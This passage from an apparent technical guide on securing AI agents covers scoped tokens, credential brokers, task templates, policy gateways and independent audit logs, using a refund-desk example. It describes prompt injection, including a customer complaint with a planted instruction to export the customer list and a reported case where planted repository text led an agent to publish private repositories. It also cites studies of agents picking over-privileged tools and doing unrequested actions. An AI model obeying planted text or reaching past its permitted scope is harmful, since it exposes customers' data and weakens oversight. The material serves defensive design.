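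Expiry would also have prevented the late refund described in the previous section. With the token above, the service would have refused agent A's request at 09:13, because the token expired at 09:10 along with the lease. A could have asked for a new token, but the authorisation server would have checked the board, found that B held the task, and refused.

The shorter-lived token would also have stopped A at 09:11, a case the fencing number alone doesn't cover. It doesn't help with a payment A makes at 09:09 just before crashing, so the desk still needs idempotency keys. The desk also needs the fencing number, because a service can accept a token just before it expires and then stall before making the payment.

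Services often accept a token for a short time after it expires, in case their clocks differ from the issuer's. With a 30-second allowance, A could have paid until 09:10:30, ten seconds after B claimed the task. The desk can avoid this overlap by setting the token to expire 30 seconds before the lease.

A company may also need to cancel a token early. Suppose the desk discovers at 09:04 that agent A is misbehaving. It can tell the authorisation server to issue A no more tokens, but the refund service will keep accepting A's existing token until 09:10 unless the change reaches it. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, argues that some delay is unavoidable when services save the results of earlier checks, and so relies mainly on very short lifetimes. With token exchange, cancelling the subject token does not automatically cancel tokens the server has already issued from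 it.

The service can instead check each token with the authorisation server when it receives one, a procedure called introspection. If each of the desk's 20,000 daily actions triggered a query, the server would handle about 14 a minute, which is a light load. However, an action would fail whenever the server was unreachable. The desk could reasonably use introspection for refunds, which are hard to reverse, and let services check tokens themselves when an agent only reads a delivery date.

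### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Agents often pass part of a task to another agent. After issuing the refund in T-417, A might ask an email agent to send the customer a confirmation. If A forwards its own token, the email agent gains the right to issue refunds, and the log attributes the email agent's actions to A. A should instead exchange its token for one that lets the email agent send one message to this customer.

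The new token records the chain by nesting one actor field inside another. The email agent is the outer actor, A is the previous actor nested inside it, and the head of customer support remains the subject. An investigator can read the sequence from a single entry. But Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are for information only, and a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The server therefore has to apply a rule such as "refuse any request that passed through agent A" when it issues the token.

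RFC 8693 allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it, so the authorisation server has to enforce the rule that a hand-over can reduce authority but never add to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems that build this rule into the token, so that any later holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. The token's cryptography protects the original limits but can't correct them if they were too broad. In some of these systems, a model selects those starting permissions.

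A hand-over may also happen inside a single service. A payment system often consists of several small programs, and passing A's token among them creates more places where it could leak. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it for a transaction token, which is tied to details such as the payment amount, so a thief who found the transaction token in a crash report could not use it to send a different amount.

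These designs do not fully address shared queues, where one agent can file a task and another can claim it later. Suppose agent B claims T-418, the export task that A filed, an hour after A's run. A's token has expired by then, so it cannot be exchanged for a new one. A simple system would issue B a token based on the queue owner's full authority, and the limits on the parent task, T-417, would no longer apply. The board therefore has to store those limits with T-418, and the server has to read them before it issues anything to B.

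Ibrahim and Li object more generally that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while the circumstances of an agent's work change. Their system stores delegations as a graph of relations and evaluates the graph at each request, so a change in conditions takes effect at once. Their formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data are good evidence that the design can work, but they reveal little about how well companies would maintain such a graph. Every decision also depends on having the current graph available.

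A graph makes it easier to withdraw the authority an agent got from one task. The email agent may be working on many tasks at once, so cancelling T-417 should end only the authority that came from T-417. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes one link in the graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent path still authorises it.

### Keeping the real secret away from the agent

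Some services do not accept short-lived tokens, and somebody has to hold the permanent keys for those that do. A credential broker is a separate component that stores these secrets and gives agents something less powerful. Hartman describes three designs:

- A proxy never gives the agent a real credential. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. This works with any service and gives the strongest isolation, but every call takes an extra step and stops if the proxy fails.
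- A minting broker uses the permanent key to obtain a temporary token, which the agent then presents to the service directly. Hartman recommends this design wherever the service supports it.
- A broker can also hand over the permanent key and arrange to cancel it after the task. Hartman advises against this except for old systems with no alternative, since a failed cancellation leaves the agent with a working key indefinitely.

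Hartman also splits the broker in two. One part decides whether to approve a request and has no access to any secret. The other holds the secrets and accepts only signed approvals. An attacker who takes over the deciding part can approve requests but cannot read the secrets.

Agents have to give a reason for each request, which goes into the log for investigators, but Hartman's rules forbid the broker from considering it when deciding. This is a sensible precaution at the refund desk, because an agent that is following a planted instruction may write a convincing reason for opening the customer list. When a request needs human approval, the broker sends it to the agent's owner or to the team that runs the service. By default, it refuses the request if nobody answers within five minutes.

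A broker helps only if agents cannot bypass it. Hartman therefore recommends using network rules to block direct connections to the protected services and regularly comparing the services' logs with the broker's. A call that appears only in a service's log suggests that someone used a credential obtained outside the broker.

The strongest objection to brokers is that they collect many valuable secrets in one place. Hartman cites LiteLLM, software that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to its published packages, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman uses the case to argue for brokers, but it also shows the risk of keeping everyone's keys in a single component. The draft rates a compromise of the broker as its most severe threat and accepts that a secret must sit briefly in the broker's memory while it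 creates a token. A well-guarded broker is still the better choice for twenty agents that would otherwise each hold permanent keys.

OpenAI's Symphony lets agents update the project board through a simple proxy, without holding the board's access token. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, the proxy accepts arbitrary requests, so an agent can't leak the token but can do anything the token permits. A refund desk would need a more restricted tool, such as one that refunds only the order named in the current task.

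Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter arrangement called SUDP, in which the user approves an exact description of an operation and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only that operation. If a manager approved a $60 refund on order 88213, the custodian would issue that refund, and the agent would never hold the payment credential.

### What short-lived credentials cost

Short-lived tokens are most likely to disrupt long tasks. If a typical task takes 20 minutes and uses three services, an agent with ten-minute tokens needs at least six of them, or about 3,000 a day across the desk. That is only about two token requests a minute, but any of them can fail partway through a task. An agent might issue a refund and then be unable to close the ticket because its token for the board has expired.

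Renewing the lease does not fix this by itself. Token exchange happens once, and Jones and colleagues warn that extending the original token's life is not expected to extend the new token's. The program around the agent must therefore request a new token after each lease renewal, preferably well before the old one expires. It should also check how much time the token has left before starting a payment. If a task waits over a weekend for a manager, whichever agent resumes it on Monday should get a new token under a new fencing number.

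All the work also comes to depend on the authorisation server. Hartman wants brokers to stop issuing credentials if any critical part fails, including the audit log. An outage at the refund desk would then stop all twenty agents within about ten minutes, as their tokens expired. Staff under pressure may create an unofficial way around the server, so Hartman provides an official one. Two people must authorise it, it lasts 30 minutes by default, and the log still records what happens. Stopping is the right default here because a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund.

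Giving each agent its own limited credential is harder when a service accepts only static keys. The desk can put a proxy in front of an old shipping system and give agents short-lived tokens for the proxy. The shipping system will still log every request under one key, so an investigator must match its log entries with the proxy's to learn which agent changed an address.

### Where the standards stand

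A company can build most of this with existing standards. RFC 8693 is a published internet standard, and SPIFFE is in wide use. The gaps are mainly in how to combine them for agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has made the most progress on this. Its working group on the identity of running software adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with a working-group version by September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, which can still change. Hartman's broker design was an individual draft and expired on 30 September.

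There is still no agreed field for an agent's name. RFC 8693 puts it in `act`, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a deployed standard for verifying long delegation chains as the central gap in accountability. For now, a desk that uses several vendors' services has to check which field each service logs.

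Progress at NIST is slower. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), was still inviting views on basic questions such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and a collection of resources and still invites feedback, but it has no practical implementation guide yet.

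The OpenID Foundation maintains standards for logging in across websites. The threat-modelling team of its community group on AI identity contributed the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. CIBA, one of the foundation's existing protocols, lets an agent request approval through a person's phone. Kasselman and colleagues note that it fits poorly when an agent needs approval partway through a task, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with autonomous agents. Both concerns apply to a refund desk, where a manager who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

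## Deciding what a task allows and checking each action

Agent A's token for T-417 allows one refund of up to $60 on order 88213. Somebody first has to decide that T-417 requires that refund and nothing else. The authorisation server then writes those limits into the token, and a component outside the agent has to compare each call the agent makes with that decision.

### Why a stranger's text cannot set permissions

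T-417 contains requests for a refund and for the customer list, and the model receives both in the same message. This is the confused deputy weakness mentioned earlier. Hardy's original example, from 1988, was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output to a billing file in that directory, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

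An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it accepts instructions from strangers, while the compiler accepted only a file name. Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. In T-417, the customer is only a source of content, since the desk's authority comes from the head of customer support.

The customer's text is still useful. Zhou and Zhang distinguish sources that can inform a decision from sources that can grant authority. The desk can use the complaint to find the order, and can check with the payment service that the customer paid $60 twice. But if the complaint included a claim that a manager had approved the export, the desk would have to look for the approval in its own records.

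### One role for the whole queue

The simplest way to set a task's scope is to write one list of permissions and give it to every agent for every task. An administrator can read the list in a few minutes, and agents rarely stop because they lack a permission. But nearly every task then gets more access than it needs. If one task a month needs the customer list, every agent can export it every day, including the agent working on T-417.

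Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, work through a similar case with a coding agent. A common type of token for the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In one reported attack, text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would not have given the agent enough access for the user's next task if that was to fix a broken build.

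### A template for each type of task

A template lists what one type of task may do. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, a person defines each template once, and software applies it whenever a task of that type starts. The desk then maintains one policy for each type of task instead of one for each of its 500 daily tasks. The software also removes any permission that the principal or the agent service lacks. The agent can use only the remaining permissions on that task.

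For a duplicate charge, the template could allow an agent to:

- read the payments on one order
- issue one refund, up to the amount of the duplicated charge, to the card that paid
- send the customer one message from a fixed form
- update the status of its own task

Software fills in the order number and the amount from the company's payment records, so T-417 allows one refund of up to $60 on one charge. The template contains nothing about the customer list, so the gateway refuses the export regardless of the text. It would also refuse if the model had ignored the planted line but requested the export because it misread a tool description.

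The permitted amount should come from the charge in question, not from a general limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spending cap of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100.

Templates should also list what agents may do, since lists of forbidden actions are easy to get around. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

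The weak point of a template is the step that selects it. If a model reads the complaint and picks the template, text planted in the complaint can lead it to pick one that allows more actions. The desk can instead let the customer choose "I was charged twice" on the web form, and the form uses that choice to select from a few templates meant for customers. Only tasks filed by staff should be able to use a template that allows exports.

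Whoever writes the template also needs to know what each tool does. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions may leave out hidden capabilities or side effects. For example, a tool described as checking for duplicate charges might download every payment made that month. No template will fit a complaint that nobody foresaw, so that task has to go to a person, which is slower but gives the agent no extra access.

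### Permissions derived from the task's wording

Software can also work out permissions from the words of each task, so that nobody has to foresee every type. PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, treats a task that a user has signed as authority for exactly the calls it implies. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account:

1. Both banks receive the signed text.
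2. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary software extracts from that program a formula for each call the bank should accept. Chase's formula fixes the recipient and sets the amount to the Citi balance divided by four.
4. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it.
5. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, Chase asks the user.

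The team tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used test of how agents handle prompt injection. They also made 634 calls that no task implied. Some changed the amount or recipient, some used a different tool, and others skipped a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. When the tasks were fully worded, it let all 100 run without questions. With the original wording, it let 71 run but not the other 29, because those left out details or referred to a file.

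These are strong results for well-written tasks, but "stopped" means that PAuth asked the user, so the protection depends on the user's answer. The team also designed the wrong calls themselves. They rewrote the unclear tasks too, so a desk whose customers write vaguely should expect far more questions.

The larger problem for a refund desk is that PAuth assumes the user has carefully reviewed the task before signing it. In T-417, the stranger wrote the task. PAuth could translate the line about the customer list into a permitted call, and the customer's signature would prove only that they had asked for it. Separate access rules would have to block the export.

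Progent checks the tool and arguments of each call against a policy, which a language model can draft from the user's request. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope as selecting permissions that cover an agent's proposed plan. But a plan is a safe basis for permissions only if no hostile text has influenced it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) therefore draws up the plan once, using only the trusted objective and the list of tools. Fixed code then checks each call against the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags.

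Some tasks on the board have a trusted objective, though a customer's complaint is not one. Suppose the head of customer support writes, "Refund the delivery fee on every order that Tuesday's storm delayed." Deriving permissions from the wording suits this task because the head of support has the authority to ask for it and the desk probably has no template for it.

### Authority that changes during a task

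Some tasks need more access than expected. Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic design in which an agent starts with a small baseline and can gain further permissions for a limited time, up to an outer limit set by its owner. A separate ceiling forbids some combinations outright. In their example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change external systems. The session stays labeled with any of these it has had, even after the permission lapses, because the model may still have the data in its context.

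Borrowing costs a certain amount per minute, which the system deducts from a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three labels. It is 1.5 with one of the labels and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. An agent with two labels that borrows one read and one write permission therefore uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, before any increase for repetition.

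The agent can see these charges, so it has a reason to return permissions early. In the paper's worked example, an agent that borrows write access only when it is ready to fix a build uses 93 units, whereas borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes would have used 240. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent borrow access to eight private repositories, one after another, and the charge climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute until the budget runs out. The ceiling, rather than the budget, stops the agent from publishing what it has read. The simulation uses numbers chosen to illustrate the design, so it is not evidence that the design would work in practice.

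The ceiling would be awkward at the refund desk. Almost every task there, including T-417, would break it by combining a stranger's text, payment records and a payment. The desk could make an exception for a customer's own payments, provided that the money can only go back to the card used for the original payment, but an exception that specific would be close to a template.

Silverlock proposes that an agent's authority should only narrow during a task. When the agent is about to receive protected data, the gateway holds the data back and removes the permissions that could leak it. The gateway releases the data only after every component that checks the agent's calls has confirmed the change. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers. At first it may also open support cases with the processor, but it loses that permission before it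 sees the report. When it then follows an instruction planted in a ledger and tries to attach the full account history to a support case, the gateway blocks it. The agent can still report to the finance team, but only through a fixed form with no free-text fields.

This would work well for T-417. Once agent A has opened the payment records, the gateway could withdraw any general email tool and leave only the standard refund message. But a rule this broad also blocks legitimate work, such as answering a second question from the same customer.

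The systems differ on what a person's approval can do. Progent lets an approval expand a running agent's policy. Silverlock lets a person approve a risky action that the template already covers, but requires a new task in a fresh environment for anything else. Silverlock's stricter rule is better for a queue that takes requests from strangers, because if planted text caused the agent to ask for more access, that text is still in the model's context when the approval arrives.

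### Why the check belongs outside the agent

It is worth telling the desk's agents never to open the customer list, but planted text can persuade them to ignore that instruction, so it is not a boundary in Silverlock's sense.

Agents also use more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had limited privileges, and three had broader access or bypassed a safeguard. The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The study measured how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

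Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but it switched to one after trying one limited tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate, which fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

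In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. Some runs added a privilege label to each tool, some added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, and some did both. For the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, the two together cut the rate of over-privileged tool selection from 38.4% to 2.9%.

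That figure understates how often models used powerful tools, because it leaves out cases where a model used one after trying all the limited ones. The model never needed a powerful tool, since each limited tool would have worked on a second attempt. With those cases included, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, down from 77.2%. Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each limited tool once and then reported the failure.

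The models in both studies predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better. But even a rate of 1% would matter at a desk that handles 500 tasks a day. Even without planted text, an agent may try the export tool if the tool that looks up one customer returns an error. The gateway refuses the call regardless of why the agent made it.

The payment service should also make its own checks. The gateway can look up which task agent A holds and what that task's template allows, but the service has the reliable record of whether a charge has already been refunded. Like a credential broker, a gateway also needs network rules that block other routes to the services. Silverlock recommends that the gateway and the network rules fail independently where possible. If a bug in the gateway let the export through, the network rules could still stop the agent from sending the file to an outside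 address.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose agent A asks to refund $60 on order 88213. The gateway first parses the request into a fixed form that lists the tool, order, amount, destination and task. It has to resolve vague references now, since "the customer's latest order" could mean a different order a minute later. It then freezes the request so that it sends the same call it checked. Silverlock notes that the DPoP signature described earlier does not cover the request body, where the amount would normally be.

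The gateway then compares the request with the template for T-417, the current fencing number and the refunds already made under this task. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes the three usual outcomes: allow the call, deny it or require a person's approval. The table shows how they would apply to T-417.

| Call by agent A | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payments on order 88213 | Allow | The template includes it |
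| Refund $60 on order 88213 to the card that paid | Allow | It matches the duplicated charge |
| Refund another $60 on order 88213 | Refuse | The template allows one refund |
| Refund $60 on a different order | Refuse | The task covers one order |
| Refund $60 to a bank account because the card has expired | Hold | The template allows this only with a manager's approval |
| Export the customer list | Refuse | The template does not include it |

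After a refusal, the agent receives a short reason and can continue with the rest of the task. In T-417, it can still issue the refund. If the gateway holds a call, the agent waits for a manager to approve it. The manager should see the order, amount and destination from the company's own records, not just the agent's explanation. Once the manager approves, the gateway must check the call again, since the lease may have lapsed or another agent may have paid the refund in the meantime.

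Finally, the gateway records the request, the result of each rule, the policy version and the outcome. It should record refusals too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt. Without a record of that attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the final email was routine or a way around the policy.

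### False alarms and approval fatigue

Checks like these add little delay. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that extracts all the text from a call's arguments and scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the organisation's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median rate, a task with 40 calls would take about a third of a second longer.

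Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers built from known techniques. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The developers chose attacks of the kinds their patterns cover, so the result is limited evidence of how well Aegis would stop others, and they acknowledge that it may miss new attacks. A request to export the customer list may not match any attack pattern, and only a policy about what the task allows would reliably catch it.

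The false alarms would be a serious problem at the refund desk. At a rate of 1.2%, a gateway would wrongly stop 240 of the desk's 20,000 daily actions. If these stops were random, about 38% of tasks would have at least one. The 1.2% estimate rests on only six cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. All six were database queries that contained the word "OR", which attackers often use to widen a query. The developers suggest making an exception for the affected tools, which might reduce the wrongful stops to far fewer than 240 a day. A desk with unusual queries might see more.

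Stricter settings can block many more legitimate calls. *Parallax* (2026) tested another checking system on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate calls. The default settings blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate calls. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate calls. At that rate, the refund desk would have 7,200 legitimate calls blocked a day.

Sending every stopped call to a person is not a good answer either. At one minute each, reviewing 240 calls would take four hours a day, and nearly all would be harmless. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it fits the earlier concern about managers who approve requests unread. Silverlock compares that problem to the Windows prompts that asked users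 to confirm too many actions.

The desk can reduce the load by refusing out-of-scope calls and holding only those its templates mark for approval. If 2% of tasks need a refund to a new account, a manager has ten decisions a day and can examine each one. The gateway can also group related requests. In the simulated attack on private repositories, the owner receives one request covering 22 repositories, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

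### Harm within the allowed scope

An agent can act within a correct scope and still make a mistake. A customer who paid once may claim to have paid twice, and an agent that misreads the records may issue the refund. The template limits the loss to $60 per refund, but 500 such refunds a day would cost $30,000. The payment service can prevent many of them by requiring two matching charges before it issues a refund. It can't detect a customer who deliberately paid twice and kept both deliveries.

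Agents also do harmless things that nobody asked for. Rashidi cites a study that found such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses them. At the refund desk, an agent might mark a complaint as resolved even though the customer had also asked about a late delivery. The template allows the agent to update the task's status, so the gateway would allow the change.

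Some actions are harmful only in combination. Changing a delivery address and replacing a lost parcel are both normal tasks, but together they let a thief redirect someone else's goods. If the two requests arrive as separate tasks, each can pass its own check. The desk therefore needs limits that apply across tasks, such as requiring approval for any replacement sent within a week of an address change. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations. To catch this theft, the history would have to continue from one task to the next.

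People and agents can also use a permitted service in ways its designers did not foresee. For example, a refund form may have a free-text field for the reason, and the customer's receipt may later show that text. An agent that has read another customer's address could write it in that field, and a gateway that checks only the order and the amount would let it through. Replacing the free text with fixed reason codes would prevent this. One of the three attacks that Parallax missed under its default settings was a web request to a plausible-looking validation service.

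Information can also leak between customers. If agent 7 keeps its context from one task to the next, an answer to one customer may draw on another's records, even though each lookup was permitted when it was made. Silverlock describes access control for an agent shared by people with different permissions as an unsolved problem, and suggests isolating the work done for each person. The refund desk can do this by starting every task with an empty context, since a refund rarely depends on information from another customer's complaint.

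### Testing the scope

The desk should test each template with calls that the gateway ought to refuse. For T-417, these include a refund of $61, a second refund, a refund on another order and the export. The tests should submit the calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. If a test relies on an agent reading planted text, the model may ignore the text and never attempt the export, and the gateway will appear to work without having checked anything. After each test, someone should confirm in the services' own records that no refund or export went through.

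Other tests should cover calls that ought to succeed, because a gateway that refused everything would pass all the tests above. These tests should include temporary errors, which were the most common reason agents turned to powerful tools in the study by Yang and colleagues. The desk should rerun the whole set whenever someone changes a template or a tool. For example, a new version of the payment lookup might return every order on an account instead of a single order.

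To find permissions that no task needs, which tests of this kind won't reveal, the desk has to compare what each template allows with what agents have used. Silverlock recommends proposing a permission for removal when many tasks have succeeded without using it, and considering a wider template when the same refusal keeps causing legitimate tasks to fail. In both cases a person decides, and the change applies only to future tasks. Repeated refusals alone are weak evidence for widening a template, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

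A review that covers too short a period can miss permissions that are rarely needed. Suppose one duplicate-charge task in 1,000 involves an expired card and so requires a refund to a bank account, and the desk handles 100 duplicate-charge tasks a day. There is about a 50% chance that a week's records will contain no such case, and a reviewer might then remove the permission to refund a bank account. Over 90 days, the chance of seeing no such case falls to about one in 8,000.

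## Choosing what to record and where

The desk needs a record of the permissions agents use so that it can remove the ones they never use. Someone investigating T-417 needs a more detailed record. Nobody can later record an action that left no trace, so the desk has to decide in advance which components keep logs and what each entry contains.

### Six places to keep a record

Six components handle some part of T-417, and any of them could keep a log.

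| Place | What it can record | What it misses | How an agent could influence the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task board | Claims, leases, fencing numbers, the task text and edits to it | What the agent does between claiming and closing the task | It may write comments and change the task's status |
| Authorisation server | Which agent requested which token, for which task and principal | What the agent did with the token | It chooses what to request |
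| Gateway | Each call with its arguments, and the decision to allow, refuse or hold it | Calls that reach a service by another route | It chooses the arguments, including any free text |
| Target service | What a caller read or changed, whatever route the call took | Calls that the gateway refused, and the task unless the token names it | It chooses the arguments |
| Host machine | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The content of encrypted traffic, and usually the task | With administrator rights, it could alter the log or switch it off |
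| Transcript | The text the model received and wrote, including planted instructions | Calls that someone else made with the agent's token | The model writes much of it |

An agent that chooses a call's arguments can put misleading text into the gateway's record, but it can't stop the gateway from recording the call. If the agent updates its own ticket, it can leave something out. The desk should therefore establish what happened mainly from the records of the authorisation server, the gateway and the services, and use the transcript to help explain it.

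The payment service's records are the best evidence that $60 left the company, because that service made the payment. No service has a record of the export request, because the gateway refused the call before it reached one. The host's log is useful when a program on the machine contacts an outside address directly, since the company has no service log for that address.

### Why two independent records are better than one

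Suppose the gateway fails to record 1% of the desk's 20,000 daily actions. Its log would give no sign of the 200 missing entries, even if it recorded the other 19,800 in more detail. If the services also keep their own logs, and these miss 1% of actions for unrelated reasons, only about two actions a day would be missing from both. Almost 400 would appear in only one log, so the desk would know that something was wrong and which actions to check.

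This works only if the two logs fail independently. If the refund service copies its entries from data the gateway sends, or both logs pass through the same collecting program, one fault can remove both records. The desk also needs a way to match entries between the logs. The gateway and the service can both record the token's identifier, but an agent may use one token several times, so they also need to record a separate number for each call.

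A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, shows the risk of relying on a single record. In July 2025, a security researcher discovered that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without an entry appearing in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the researcher's account, explains that the log normally lists such a read as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access. When the Copilot entry was missing, no file-access entry showed that the file had been read.

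According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers. A company that used Copilot before then cannot treat a missing log entry as proof that nobody read a file. Pistachio adds that entries could go missing by chance, and that another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes no specific harm, but this is weak reassurance because the missing log entries would have helped companies find any.

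A vendor's documentation isn't enough to show that a log is complete. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers changed an agent's settings, then waited 24 hours for the log entries that Microsoft's documentation listed. Four kinds of entry did not appear, including those for removing an agent's login requirement and for switching off the record of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. When the researchers repeated the test in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the fault.

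The refund desk can run the same kind of test. Someone performs one action of each type at a known time, then looks for it in every log that should contain it. The actions should include changing the logging settings. The desk should repeat the test after each update, because the update may have broken a log that worked before.

### What a usable record contains

A record needs enough fields to connect an action to its task, its authority and its outcome. The example values below come from agent B's refund on T-417.

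| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T-417 | Which request the action served |
| Attempt | 2 | Which run of the task it belonged to |
| Agent | refund-agent-b | Which running agent made the call |
| Principal | head-of-support | Whose authority the agent used |
| Credential identifier | 9a40d5 | Which token to look for in the other logs |
| Fencing number | 2 | Whether the agent's claim was current |
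| Action and arguments | Refund $60 on order 88213 to the card that paid | What the agent asked for |
| Policy version and decision | Duplicate-charge template, version 12: allow | Which rules applied at the time, and how |
| Result | Paid | What the service did |
| Time | 09:12:00 | When it happened |
| Preceding event | Record 4 | What the agent had done just before |

The policy version should be recorded because templates change, and an investigator who checks a March refund against the June template may find a violation where there was none. The desk should also store the task text that each attempt received and the version of the model and its instructions. It should store these once per attempt, since copying them into all 40 records would waste space.

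The gateway should log the request and its decision before it sends a call, and add the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes between the two, the log will contain a request with no result, and the desk will know to ask the payment service what happened. If the gateway logged only after the reply, the same crash would leave no record of the call.

### Six records for T-417

The six records below follow the timeline of the double refund, but with the tokens, template and gateway in place. All six list the head of customer support as principal. Records 1 and 2 come from the board, and the others come from the gateway.

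| No. | Time | Agent and fencing number | Action | Decision | Result | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | A, 1 | Claim T-417 | Allow | Lease until 09:10:00 | Task created |
| 2 | 09:10:20 | B, 2 | Claim T-417 | Allow | Lease until 09:20:20 | 1 |
| 3 | 09:10:50 | B, 2 | Read the payments on order 88213 | Allow | Not stored | 2 |
| 4 | 09:11:20 | B, 2 | Export the customer list | Refuse: not in template | Not sent | 3 |
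| 5 | 09:12:00 | B, 2 | Refund $60 on order 88213 | Allow | Paid | 4 |
| 6 | 09:13:00 | A, 1 | Refund $60 on order 88213 | Refuse: old fencing number | Not sent | 1 |

Record 6's preceding event is record 1, so A was continuing the run that had stalled at 09:00, before B did anything. If the records were read only in time order, record 6 would look like an attempt to take a second payment straight after the first. Recording the retry (record 2) is just as important, because without it an investigator would see B's actions but not how B came to be working on A's task.

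Many systems log only completed changes. Such a log would keep the two claims and the payment but omit record 4, the only evidence in the table that an agent tried to export the customer list. T-417 would then look like a routine refund, and nobody would have a reason to read the task text, find the planted line and check whether other customers had sent the same one.

The gateway should log reads too, because an agent can leak data without changing anything. Logging the number of records returned and their identifiers, rather than their full contents, is often enough to distinguish a lookup of one customer from a download of 40,000.

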